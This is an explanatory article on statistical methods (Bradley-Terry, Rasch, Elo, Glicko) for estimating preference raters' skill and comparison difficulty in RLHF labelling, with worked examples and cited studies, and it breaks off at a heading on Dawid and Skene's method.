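# Rating Raters and Comparisons Together to Route Hard Preference Labels

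## Preference labels, rater skill and what makes a comparison hard

Developers of language models collect many human judgements about which of two responses is better. Raters differ in reliability, and some comparisons are harder to judge than others. A family of statistical methods estimates both rater reliability and comparison difficulty from the same judgements. Some of these methods derive from chess ratings, others from the theory of educational tests. Developers can use them to decide who should judge which comparisons, and especially which ones to send to an expert.

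Each data point is a preference label, which records which of two responses to a prompt a rater judged better. The rater may be a person or a model standing in for one. The prompt and its two responses make up a comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, a small, older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change. The rater chose GPT-4's answer. The label records only that choice, not how sure the rater was or why they made it.

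Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such labels into a training signal. The developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on demonstrations of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of model outputs, because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. The developer trains a reward model on their labels. This is usually another language model whose final layer outputs a single score for one response to one prompt. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model so that its responses earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the labels. Developers often treat the labels as a gold standard, although Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that noise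 rates in many preference datasets exceed 20%.

What connects labels to scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model. If response A has score s_A and response B has score s_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(s_B − s_A)).

With s_A = 2 and s_B = 1 this gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so A should win roughly 73 of every 100 judgements. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same result. Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1928 for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts this history and lists many ways to derive the formula.

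Fitting a reward model means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. A surprising label therefore changes the scores more than an expected one. When the model scores A one point above B, a label for B shifts the scores by an amount proportional to 0.73, and a label for A by an amount proportional to 0.27. If A really is better, each mistaken label at this gap shifts the scores nearly three times as much as a correct one, in the wrong direction.

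The model also makes several assumptions about raters, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Every response has one fixed true score, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution. The same bias term covers carelessness, ignorance and a different view of what a good answer is.

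### Two contests that share a formula

If s_A is the skill of a rater and s_B is the difficulty of a comparison, the same curve gives the probability that the rater gets the comparison right. This is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch proposed in 1960 for people taking tests. For example, a rater of skill 2 gets a comparison of difficulty 1 right 73% of the time. Hamilton and colleagues explain the link by describing a comparison of player i with player j as a test for i whose difficulty equals j's strength.

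A label is "right" here if it matches a reference answer, which may be a known answer, an expert's ruling, a consensus or a later measurement. Rater skill is a number that rises with the chance of a match, and comparison difficulty is a number that rises as raters of a given skill become less likely to match. But preference data often have no reference answer. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) compares labelling by a crowd to a test whose correct answers nobody yet knows.

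One repair is necessary before the Rasch curve fits a choice between two responses. Take a rater of skill 1 and a comparison of difficulty 3. The plain formula gives a 12% chance of being right, but a rater who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Test theorists handle this with a guessing parameter, which for two options becomes a guessing floor of 50%:

P(match) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/(1 + exp(difficulty − skill)).

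The same rater now has a 56% chance. The floor assumes that raters choose at random when a comparison is too hard for them, so it doesn't hold if something in the wrong response attracts them.

Papers use the word "pairwise" for both contests, so it is easy to misapply a result about one to the other. In a contest between responses, the players are the texts or the models that wrote them, the rater is the referee, and the preferred text wins. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between two anonymous models. Sun and colleagues give its size as 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 matches per model. Reward modelling uses the same kind of contest, but a given response is typically compared with only one other, once, so the reward model has to work out its score from features of the text instead of a record of past matches.

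A rater can be treated as a player whose opponent is the comparison, and the rater wins by matching the reference answer. Educational software has used this setup for years. *A Multivariate Elo-based Learner Model for Adaptive Educational Systems* (2019) describes the standard version, in which students play against questions, and *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023) gives the usual logistic formula with an exercise's rating in place of the opponent's. The chess systems Elo and Glicko can rate comparisons in this way or rate responses against each other, but a high rating means that people get the comparison wrong in the first case and that they like the response in the second.

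There is also a hybrid, which adds a quality parameter for each rater to the contest between responses. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) belongs to this line of work, and the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun gives its common form:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(s_A − s_B))).

Here β is the rater's discrimination, or how sharply their choices follow the gap in quality. On a gap of 2 points, a rater with β = 1 chooses the better response 88% of the time, and a rater with β = 3 does so 99.8% of the time. On a gap of 0.1, where the two responses are almost equally good, the rates are 52% and 57%, so tripling β adds only about 5 percentage points.

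The hybrid has no separate number for difficulty, so it can treat a comparison as hard only when the gap between the two responses is small. It cannot represent a comparison in which one response is far worse but most raters cannot tell.

### Where the difficulty comes from

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement by whether they come from the data, the task or the annotator (the usual word in papers for a rater). Sorting them by remedy is more useful for deciding where to send a comparison, and it separates near ties, lack of knowledge or time, unclear instructions and conflicts of values.

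Some comparisons are hard because the two responses are nearly tied. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories, each pair written by two models from the same premise, and had to choose one story from each pair. In the pairs that compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, R1 took 42.9% of the votes, which is statistically compatible with an even split. Across all 60 pairs, agreement between the readers was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An expert can add little to a near tie because there is little difference to find. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that raters who must choose between tied responses pick at random. That is probably too simple for the stories, because checks in the 2026 study suggested that the readers were weighing different qualities,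 not clicking carelessly. Where neither story is clearly better, taste may well decide the vote.

A comparison can also be hard because the rater lacks the knowledge to judge it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why raters disagreed on comparisons. One prompt, from number theory, asks about an algorithm for finding a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes and does not find generators. A rater who has studied number theory will see the mistake in seconds, but to other raters the answer may look right because it is confident and names a classical algorithm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists raters' preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data, and includes fact-checking and expert labels among the remedies. Persuasive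 errors can also push unskilled raters below the guessing floor of 50% accuracy.

Raters can make up for some missing knowledge by taking time to look things up. They can find out who the South African president is with one search, but checking a long research report takes much longer. The experts hired for *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports.

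A comparison can be hard even for a knowledgeable rater if the prompt is vague. Zhang and colleagues also examined the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response describes itself in prose as a robust and scalable database, while the other acts as the server and prints a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and a database engineer has no special authority over which one the user meant. More context can help. For example, an answer to "Is coffee good for you?" that focuses on antioxidants suits most people but may be bad advice for someone with hypertension. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators follow-up questions and answers about the imagined user for queries like this one, and agreement between human evaluators rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The gain was modest, so vague prompts were evidently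 not the only source of disagreement. They are common, though. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets used for benchmarking, and all three language models they consulted judged that 1,881 of them needed further context.

The last source of difficulty is a conflict of values. Suppose someone asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other lists some methods. Two careful raters who fully understand both responses can still choose differently. A comparison is contested when careful, informed raters split on it because their values or purposes differ. According to *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), better guidelines and corrected mistakes remove some disagreement, but not disagreement that comes from personal beliefs. Expertise does not remove it either,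 at least in mental health, where *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found that experts' disagreements reflected different clinical philosophies.

So an expert can be expected to resolve comparisons that were hard because the rater lacked knowledge, or lacked time if someone pays for the extra hours. When the instruction is unclear, an expert helps only if they happen to know what the user wanted. An expert mostly won't resolve near ties or conflicts of values, and their label may then look more authoritative in the dataset than the one it replaced. The experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, agreed with one another on only 55% of their rankings.

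Sending every disputed comparison to a specialist would probably leave many disagreements unresolved. Zhang and colleagues looked for causes in samples of disagreements from two datasets, allowing several causes per case. Errors in a response, which an expert might catch, played a part in 14% of the cases from one dataset and 24% from the other. Underspecified prompts played a part in 20% and 22%, and disagreement about the right length in 38% and 44%.

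However, these shares measure disagreement, which is an imperfect guide to difficulty. If every rater falls for the same fluent mistake, they agree, and the comparison isn't counted as disputed. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) scored the difficulty of labelling medical abstracts. For the training data, it based the score on how well the crowd's labels matched a predictive model's. The score correlated with agreement among workers at only 0.30 to 0.34.

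### Why raw scores mislead

Suppose, for now, that every comparison has a reference answer. If every rater labels every comparison, we can measure a rater's skill as the share of their labels that match the reference answers, and a comparison's difficulty as the share of its labels that do not. In the following invented case, two raters, Ruth and Omar, label 200 comparisons each but get different mixtures of easy and hard ones.

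| | Easy comparisons | Hard comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 19 of 20 right (95%) | 126 of 180 right (70%) |
| Omar | 144 of 180 right (80%) | 10 of 20 right (50%) |

Ruth is more accurate than Omar on both easy and hard comparisons, and on the hard ones he does no better than chance. Yet she gets 145 of 200 right overall (72.5%) and he gets 154 of 200 (77%), so a manager who ranked them by raw accuracy would promote Omar, the weaker rater.

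The error rates for the comparisons are misleading too. Adding up the columns gives 18.5% errors on the easy comparisons and 32% on the hard ones, a gap of 13.5 points. For either rater alone, the gap is 25 points or more. Ruth did most of the hard comparisons, and her skill makes them look easier than they are.

With other numbers, the apparent order of difficulty can reverse too. Suppose a strong rater is right on 95% of easy comparisons and 85% of hard ones, while a weak rater is right on 60% and 50%. If the strong rater gets all the hard comparisons and the weak rater gets all the easy ones, the hard comparisons show 15% errors and the easy ones 40%. A sensible manager would assign the work this way, so the raw counts become less reliable as work is better matched to raters' skill.

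Real projects are at least as uneven as the example of Ruth and Omar. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faulty items in image datasets, collected 496,377 votes from 933 medical crowd workers, who each cast between 1 and 15,630 votes. Because of this imbalance, it modelled worker skill and item difficulty together instead of counting votes.

Overlap is what makes the joint estimate possible. Suppose a single rater labels comparisons i and j and gets exactly one of them right. Under the plain Rasch model, the probability that i was the one they got wrong is

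1/(1 + exp(difficulty of j − difficulty of i)),

and the rater's skill has dropped out. A better rater produces fewer mixed results of this sort, but the mixed results point the same way whoever produces them. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) relies on this identity to rank test items by difficulty without ever estimating the people who answered them. In effect the two comparisons have played a Bradley-Terry match against each other, with the rater as the pitch. If no rater had labelled both an easy and a hard comparison, there would be no such matches between the two groups, and no calculation could tell a gap in skill from a gap in difficulty.

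Rater skill cancels exactly only when the curve has no guessing floor. With a floor, skill and difficulty have to be estimated together. The cancellation also requires someone to know which of the two labels was right.

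## Rating raters and comparisons with Elo and Glicko

Chess organisers don't know players' true strength, so they keep a running rating for each player and correct both players' ratings after every game. If we treat the rater and the comparison as the two players, each label is a game that changes both ratings. For now, we again assume that someone can say which label was right.

### Elo

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised the system that the United States Chess Federation introduced in 1960. Its update has two steps, which Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System*, set out for any two-player game. The first step turns the gap in ratings into an expected score, which here is the rater's predicted chance of a match:

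E = 1/(1 + 10^((comparison's rating − rater's rating)/400)).

This is the Rasch curve in different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and one unit of skill in the Rasch formula is worth about 174 points. The second step compares E with the observed score S, which is 1 for a match and 0 for a miss:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E).

K is the step size. Suppose a rater at 1700 labels a comparison rated 1500, so E is 0.76. With K = 24, a match raises the rater's rating by 24 × 0.24, or about 6 points, and a miss lowers it by 24 × 0.76, or about 18. The comparison's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. A rater whose rating is too low will do better than expected on average, so the rating rises until gains and losses balance on average.

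K is hard to choose. With K = 24, a comparison that starts at 1500 and belongs near 1800 needs more than 20 straight wins over raters at 1700 to get there, and few comparisons receive 20 labels. A larger K gets it there sooner but makes other ratings fluctuate more. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, complained that on some online chess servers a couple of hours of play could change a rating drastically.

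A common compromise is to lower K as a player gains experience. Maitra and colleagues give 60, 30 and 16 as the baseline values on major online chess systems. If the new comparison has K = 60 and the experienced rater has K = 16, a miss now raises the comparison's rating by 46 points and lowers the rater's by 12. The exact values may not matter much. When Maitra and colleagues tried twelve combinations of K values and cutoffs on 4.6 million games of Ludo, the F1 score, a 0-to-1 measure of predictive accuracy, stayed between 0.548 and 0.554. Ludo is a dice game, though, and the choice could matter more where skill has a larger effect on the result.

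The number of games is also a poor measure of how certain a rating is. We learn little about a rater from ten labels on very easy comparisons, or from ten labels on comparisons that nobody has rated before.

### Glicko

Mark Glickman, a statistician, invented Glicko in the mid-1990s to account for uncertainty in players' ratings. *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments* (Glickman, 1999) presents it as a quick approximation to a statistical model that was too slow to fit regularly for tens of thousands of players. Each player has a rating and a rating deviation (RD), which is the standard deviation of the estimate. If the model holds, a player's true strength lies within two RDs of the rating about 95% of the time. The usual maximum RD is 350, which is assigned to players about whom nothing is known.

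ICCF (2025), the federation for correspondence chess, uses an extension of Glicko and explains why both players' RDs matter. If your opponent has played only a few rated games, a result against them is weak evidence of your strength, so it should barely change your rating.

The formulas below follow Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, leaving out the advantage that White has in chess. They update one player, with rating r and deviation RD, after a single game against an opponent with rating r_opp and deviation RD_opp:

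q = ln(10)/400 ≈ 0.00576

g(RD_opp) = 1/√(1 + 3q² × RD_opp²/π²)

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−g(RD_opp) × (r − r_opp)/400))

d² = 1/(q² × g(RD_opp)² × E × (1 − E))

new RD = 1/√(1/RD² + 1/d²)

new r = r + q × (new RD)² × g(RD_opp) × (S − E)

The factor g gives a result less weight when the opponent's rating is uncertain. It equals 1 when the rating is certain, 0.98 when the opponent's RD is 60 and 0.67 when it is 350. Because g also multiplies the rating gap, a smaller g moves the expected score closer to one half.

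The quantity d² is the variance of the estimate that this game alone would give. It is smallest when the players are evenly matched, because a predictable result gives little information. The formula for the new RD adds the precision of the old estimate, 1/RD², to the precision of the new evidence, 1/d². In the last formula, the factor multiplying (S − E) plays the role of Elo's K, but it depends on how much is known about each player.

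Suppose a rater at 1700 with an RD of 60 gets a new comparison wrong. The comparison has the default rating of 1500 and an RD of 350.

| | Rater | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before (RD) | 1700 (60) | 1500 (350) |
| g, from the opponent's RD | 0.669 | 0.982 |
| Expected score E | 0.684 | 0.244 |
| Observed score S | 0 | 1 |
| d | 558 | 412 |
| New RD | 59.7 | 266.7 |
| Effective K | 13.7 | 402 |
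| Change in rating | −9.4 | +304 |
| Rating after | 1690.6 | 1804 |

One wrong label lowers the rater's rating by 9 points and raises the comparison's by 304. Most of the difference comes from the squared RD in the last formula, which is 20 times larger for the comparison even after the update. The discount g adds a factor of about 1.5, because the rater's strength is well known and the comparison's is not. The comparison's result was also slightly more surprising, which accounts for the remaining factor of 1.1. The difference is sensible because the rater has a long record that one more miss hardly changes, whereas nobody knew anything about the comparison until a good rater got it wrong.

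The new rating of 1804 is still very uncertain. The range within two RDs of it runs from about 1270 to 2340, which covers everything from easy to nearly impossible. If a second rater with the same rating and RD as the first now labels the comparison correctly, the comparison's rating drops to 1634 and its RD to 216.

The two expected scores, 0.684 and 0.244, do not add up to 1 because each allows only for uncertainty about the other side's rating. To forecast a label, Glickman combines both RDs in one discount, g(√(RD² + RD_opp²)). The rater's chance is then 0.68 and the comparison's is 0.32. If the comparison had the same rating of 1500 but an RD of 50, the rater's chance would be 0.75. Routing needs this forecast, which will always be vague for a new comparison.

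Glicko is fast, but its result depends on the order of the labels. With a wrong label first and a right one second, the comparison ended at 1634. With the same labels in reverse order, it ended at 1663. Glicko was designed to process all the results from a stretch of time, called a rating period, together, which in this case gives 1645. But according to Glickman, as quoted in glicko2.js, Glicko-2 works best with an average of at least 10 to 15 games per player in each period. A busy rater can reach that in an afternoon, but a comparison that only three people label falls far short.

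Another technique from Glicko-Boost suits labelling well. Glickman runs the update once, then runs it again from everyone's original rating, using the opponents' new ratings. In his example with eight fictitious players, one player loses 204 points in the first pass but only 180 in the second, because the people who beat him turned out to be stronger than their old ratings suggested. The rater in the table would lose 6 points in the second pass instead of 9. Part of this reduction is double counting, since the rater's own miss helped raise the comparison's rating. The reduction is better justified if other raters have failed the same comparison in the meantime.

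### What changes over time

People's skill changes, so Glicko lets the RD grow between rating periods:

RD at the start of the next period = √(RD² + c²), up to a maximum of 350.

With c = 20 and monthly periods, a rater whose RD is 60 returns from a month off with an RD of 63 and from a year off with an RD of 92. In Glickman's chess example, RD typically increases by 2 or 3 points over one month. Some increase makes sense for raters too, because they learn the subject, forget the guidelines or lose interest.

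A comparison's prompt and two responses don't change over time, so its c should be zero. If c were 20 for comparisons too, the RD of one that sat in a database for a year would rise from 60 to 92, and the next label would move its rating about twice as far as it should. The R package PlayerRatings accepts zero for c, but according to R Documentation's *glicko {PlayerRatings}* it takes a single value for all players. To let RD grow over time for raters but not for comparisons, a project would have to handle one of them separately.

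Glicko-2 adds a third number for each player, the volatility σ, which measures how erratically the player's strength seems to move. *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances* gives the reason for it. A model with a fixed rate of drift can't account for sudden changes in ability, such as the abrupt jumps that occur in human development. In Glickman's formulas, which Surf Wiki's *Glicko rating system* reproduces, volatility widens the uncertainty before the update:

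RD* = √(RD² + σ²).

The update then uses RD* in place of RD. (Glicko-2 works on a scale where one unit is about 174 points, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same.) An iterative calculation raises σ when a player's results are more surprising than the ratings and RDs can explain. A rater with an RD of 60 and a volatility of 10 points has an RD* of 61. If a run of surprising results raises the volatility to 40 points, RD* becomes 72, and each label moves the rating about 40% further.

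For a rater, this may pick up a real event, such as finishing a training course or starting to click at random. It makes little sense for a comparison, because its text does not suddenly become harder. If three strong raters fail an easy comparison one afternoon, something has probably happened to the raters, the guidelines or the answer key. Setting σ to zero for comparisons makes RD* equal to RD and removes the effect.

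A comparison's difficulty can change even when its text stays the same. If a prompt asks who the president of South Africa is, an election can change which response is right, and raters may take some time to catch up. It is safer to treat such a comparison as new after the event, with an RD of 350, than to give every comparison in the dataset some volatility.

### The guessing floor

Elo and Glicko assume that a badly outmatched player almost never wins, so, like the plain Rasch curve, they leave out the 50% floor from guessing. If a comparison is so hard that every rater guesses, it wins half its games. Its rating then settles where the expected score is one half, so the hardest comparison in the dataset ends up rated near the average of the raters who judged it.

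Worse, its rating depends on who those raters were. If they average 1400, the comparison settles near 1400. If a manager sends it to experts who average 1900, it settles near 1900. (Selective assignment causes other distortions, but this one would occur even if managers assigned the raters at random within each group.)

The remedy is the same correction as for the Rasch curve, which Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, a collection of problems with numerical difficulty scores, also use for multiple-choice questions. In Elo's terms, the chance of a match becomes

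0.5 + 0.5 × E.

The table shows how plain Elo rates comparisons whose labels follow this corrected formula. All the raters have a true rating of 1700.

| True difficulty | Share of labels that match | Where plain Elo puts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1300 | 95% | 1171 |
| 1700 | 75% | 1509 |
| 2100 | 55% | 1668 |
| 2500 | 50.5% | 1697 |

The comparisons at 2100 and 2500 are 400 points apart, but plain Elo separates them by only 29. This compression is worst at the hard end, which is a problem for routing hard comparisons to experts. Guessing also distorts raters' ratings. A rater at 1500 who guesses on an impossible comparison rated 1700 has an expected score of 0.24 but an actual average of 0.5, so with K = 24 the rater gains about 6 points per guess on average. A rater at 1900 who guesses on the same comparison loses about 6.

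The simplest fix is to use the corrected probability in Elo's update, so that a rating changes by K × (S − 0.5 − 0.5E). Ratings then settle at the right values, but the steps are still the wrong size because an impossible comparison's rating rises or falls by half of K on every label, even though each label is a coin toss.

Calculating how much evidence each label provides gives a better rule. Under the corrected formula, the chance of a miss is 0.5 × (1 − E), half the plain chance at every level of difficulty. Halving all the chances doesn't change their ratios, so a miss provides the same evidence as it did without the floor. In the example of the rater at 1700, the comparison therefore still gains 304 points.

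A match is weaker evidence than before, since luck may have produced it. If the rater had matched the reference answer, plain Glicko would have taken 98 points from the comparison, and a version with the floor would take roughly 60. In Elo's terms, the rater's (S − E) stays at −E after a miss but shrinks from 1 − E to

E × (1 − E)/(1 + E)

after a match. When E is close to zero both steps are tiny, as they should be when everyone is guessing. The drawback is that a comparison whose rating is far too high by mistake will come down slowly.

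An RD should also fall more slowly when matches are less informative. When rater and comparison are evenly matched, a two-way choice carries on average one third of the information assumed in the plain formula, so reaching the same RD takes about three times as many labels. Correcting E but not the formula for d² makes ratings look more certain than they are.

Luck causes a related problem in rating systems for games. In the Ludo data, Maitra and colleagues found that the log-odds of winning rose by 0.0046 per rating point, compared with the 0.0058 that Elo's formula implies, so a rating lead was worth about a fifth less than Elo assumes. *Paired Comparisons for Games of Chance* (Cowan, 2023) generalises Glicko to games with a large element of luck. The online game Duelyst II uses this system, and Cowan reports that it outperforms Glicko-2 there. Either player can get lucky in such games,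 but only the rater can in labelling, so the correction raises the lower end of the curve and leaves the upper end at 1.

When a fluent error pulls raters below the floor, the comparison wins more often than any rating can explain, so its rating keeps rising instead of settling, which makes it easy to spot. Such a rise suggests either a persuasive mistake in one of the responses or a wrong reference answer, and both are worth checking.

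### Raters never meet raters

Any chess player can play any other, but in labelling every game is between a rater and a comparison, so the network of games is bipartite. Two raters are linked only by overlapping labels, which may provide too little information to compare them.

Cooper, Deterding and Tsapakos (2016) tested this worry in *Player Rating Systems for Balancing Human Computation Games*. Human computation games turn useful work, such as folding proteins, into puzzles for volunteers. Cooper and colleagues wanted to give each volunteer puzzles of a suitable difficulty, which meant rating people against puzzles.

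They started with chess, where both kinds of network are possible. From a large set of professional games, they removed draws and players with fewer than 100 games, which left 262,648 games among 5,321 players. To imitate the labelling setup, they divided the players at random into two groups and kept only games between the groups. They then drew a second sample with the same numbers of players and games, without that restriction. In each sample, they computed Elo ratings from 10,000 games and used 500 later games to test whether the higher-rated player won. They repeated this 50 times with groups of equal size and 50 times with one group holding about 5% of the players.

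The restriction did not make Elo's predictions worse. Elo's median error, the share of games it predicted wrongly, was between 0.36 and 0.40, against 0.42 or 0.43 for always predicting a win for White. In three of the four setups, the kind of sample used to produce the ratings made no difference. In the fourth, where the groups were unequal in size and the games to predict were between them, the two-sided sample did better, with an error of 0.36 against 0.39. This is probably because a few players in the small group had played over 200 games each, which made their ratings very precise. A labelling project with a few very active raters would be similar.

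The most useful result for ranking raters is that ratings from the two-sided samples also predicted games between players on the same side, even though the ratings used no such games. The error was 0.40, the same as for ratings from the unrestricted samples. But Elo beat the baseline by only 2 or 3 percentage points in most of these chess tests, so there was little advantage for the restriction to reduce.

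Cooper and colleagues then turned to Paradox, a game in which people solve constraint puzzles that help prove that software is free of certain errors. A player wins by reaching a level's target score. The logs held 5,671 matches among 348 players and 2,442 levels. Keeping only players and levels with at least 10 matches left 1,507 matches, 121 players and 70 levels. They drew 50 random samples, each with 750 matches to compute the ratings and 37 to test them. Besides Elo and Glicko-2, they tested TrueSkill, Microsoft's rating system for Xbox Live, which tracks uncertainty as Glicko-2 does and can also rate teams.

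| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Always predict that the player wins | 0.22 |
| Elo | 0.19 |
| Glicko-2 | 0.16 |
| TrueSkill | 0.16 |

The differences were statistically significant, except the one between Glicko-2 and TrueSkill. But with 37 test matches, errors of 0.22, 0.19 and 0.16 amount to 8, 7 and 6 wrong predictions. All 50 samples drew their test matches from the last 5% of the log, or about 75 matches, so the samples overlapped heavily and the significance tests probably overstate the evidence. It seems that ratings helped in this one game and that tracking uncertainty helped a bit more.

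This test differs even more from a labelling project. Requiring 10 matches removed the 97% of levels that had little data, and most comparisons in a labelling project also have little data. Cooper and colleagues list as an open question how many attempts per player and per task the ratings need. They also scored only whether the favourite won, which doesn't show whether favourites given a 70% chance win 70% of the time. Someone deciding whether to pay an expert needs to know that. Finally, a Paradox player cannot reach a target score by tossing a coin, so the test did not involve the guessing floor.

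### Where people have used such ratings

The practice is older in games than in labelling. Cooper and colleagues mention Jumpcraft, a platform game whose developers used TrueSkill to rate both players and the levels other players had built.

The chess server Lichess publishes ratings for its players and puzzles. Ding and colleagues used these ratings for more than 76,000 puzzles in their benchmark, and also rated problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They used Glicko-2 and treated each attempt as a game between the person and the problem. The two sites had already rated the people, so the researchers only had to estimate the problems' difficulty, which is easier than estimating both when neither is known. Each difficulty comes with an uncertainty. On a scale from 0 to 1, one sample puzzle has a difficulty of 0.07 ± 0.03 and another 0.42 ± 0.19, so the second could be anything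 from fairly easy to hard.

The language models that Ding and colleagues tested generally did worse as rated difficulty rose, but Claude 3 Opus did better on complex chess puzzles than on simpler ones. Difficulty ratings based on people's attempts may therefore be a poor guide to what is hard for a model, which matters if some of the raters are models.

Lichess modifies Glicko-2 by rating games one at a time, without rating periods, and by keeping the RD of active players from falling below a set minimum. The same changes would also suit live labelling, where a manager wants an up-to-date rating before assigning the next comparison.

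In the talk *Applying Game Rating Systems to Data Labeling*, Ford (2021), an engineer at the data-labelling company Scale AI, described how the company used game ratings to track the performance of crowd workers who label language data and judge search results.

Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, rate AI agents that look for faults in data pipelines. One model, the generator, plants a fault, and another, the solver, has to name its source. Both start at 1500, and Glicko-2 updates their ratings. The solver wins only if it answers correctly and has inspected at least half of the evidence that leads to the fault. Otherwise the generator wins. Kwok and colleagues thus deal with lucky guesses by refusing to count them as wins, rather than by allowing for them in the formula. On average, 18% of the correct answers from the seven commercial models they tested lacked that support. A labelling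 project could do something similar by asking raters to point to the error that decided their choice, but each label would take longer, and the rule would be somewhat unfair to raters who were right for a reason that nobody had listed.

DataTrace rates the solver against the generator as a whole, so the rating shows whether the solver is keeping up with the generator but not which individual faults are hard. Measuring the difficulty of each fault would require giving it its own rating and RD, and enough attempts to bring the RD down.

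## Scoring a label when there is no answer key

Elo and Glicko can update a rating only after someone has decided whether the rater's label was right. A project can mix in comparisons with known answers, pay an expert to judge the real ones, measure which response helped people, or check whether other raters agree. Checking agreement is by far the cheapest, but it can rank an expert who caught an error below the raters who missed it.

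### Known answers, expert rulings and measured outcomes

Many projects mix comparisons with known answers into a rater's ordinary work without marking them. The main drawback is that this takes many labels. If one comparison in ten is a test, a rater has to label 200 comparisons to complete 20 tests. A rater who gets 16 of those 20 right could still have a true accuracy from about 58% to 92%.

Someone also has to write the tests, and may be tempted to choose ones with an obvious answer. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, a study of which instructions help people solve problems, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) included comparisons with one clearly incorrect option and dropped the seven users who failed these and similar attention checks. Such tests catch people who aren't reading, but they can't separate a good rater from an excellent one, because both pass every test. Hidden tests also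 rate only the raters. The comparisons the project wants labelled still have no known winner, so their difficulty stays unknown.

Even when there is an answer key, it can be wrong. In a talk on *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Qiu, Carroll and Allen used a 1982 SAT question about how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn to the 3 you would expect from the ratio of the radii. The person who set the exam got it wrong. If a hidden test used a key with an error like this, raters who understood the problem would lose marks.

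If an expert judges the real comparisons, a project can rate both the raters and the comparisons. But experts are slow and expensive, and their mistakes count against raters who were right. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time, a rater is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The rater will disagree with the expert on 14% of comparisons, and the expert will be wrong in about two thirds of those cases.

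Using a model to check labels is cheaper, and *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes several ways to do it. In the simplest, GPT-4o scores both responses, and a label counts as wrong if the rejected response gets the higher score. Another trains a reward model on the dataset, ranks the labels by how far the chosen response outscores the rejected one, and treats a fixed percentage at the bottom as mistakes. The developer therefore sets the number of errors in advance. The reward model will also have learned any mistake that most raters share, because it was trained on the labels it is checking.

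Labels can be scored against measured outcomes instead of anyone's verdict. Balepur and colleagues had language models write two step-by-step plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. Users picked the plan they thought would help them more, then worked through one of the two, assigned at random, with a calculator or a web search. The 126 users produced 5,584 preference labels and 4,388 attempts. Because one plan might get stronger users by chance, they fitted a relative of the Rasch model to the users' accuracy and speed, with a skill for each user and a difficulty for each question and plan. They counted the plan with the lower difficulty as more helpful.

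The plan most users preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions. One trivia question asked which country the Auckland Aces' sport came from. Users preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when someone tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the job into two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it got the answer. This would be hard to foresee from reading the plans.

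Some of the mismatch is probably noise. Only about seven people attempted each plan, so luck must sometimes have made the worse plan look better. These errors in the reference answer pull everyone's accuracy towards 50%. But Balepur and colleagues found that users were about as fast and accurate with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen. This result doesn't depend on deciding which plan was better, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

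The study cost $4,000, or about $13 per pair of plans, and some participants took course credit instead of money. It was possible only because the questions had answers that could be checked. Even then, a reference answer of this kind may give a rating system little information. A rater who matches it 52% of the time is 2 percentage points above the guessing floor. Under the floor-corrected Elo formula, the comparisons' ratings would settle about 550 points above that rater's, and hardly any rater would stand out.

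### Dawid and Skene's method

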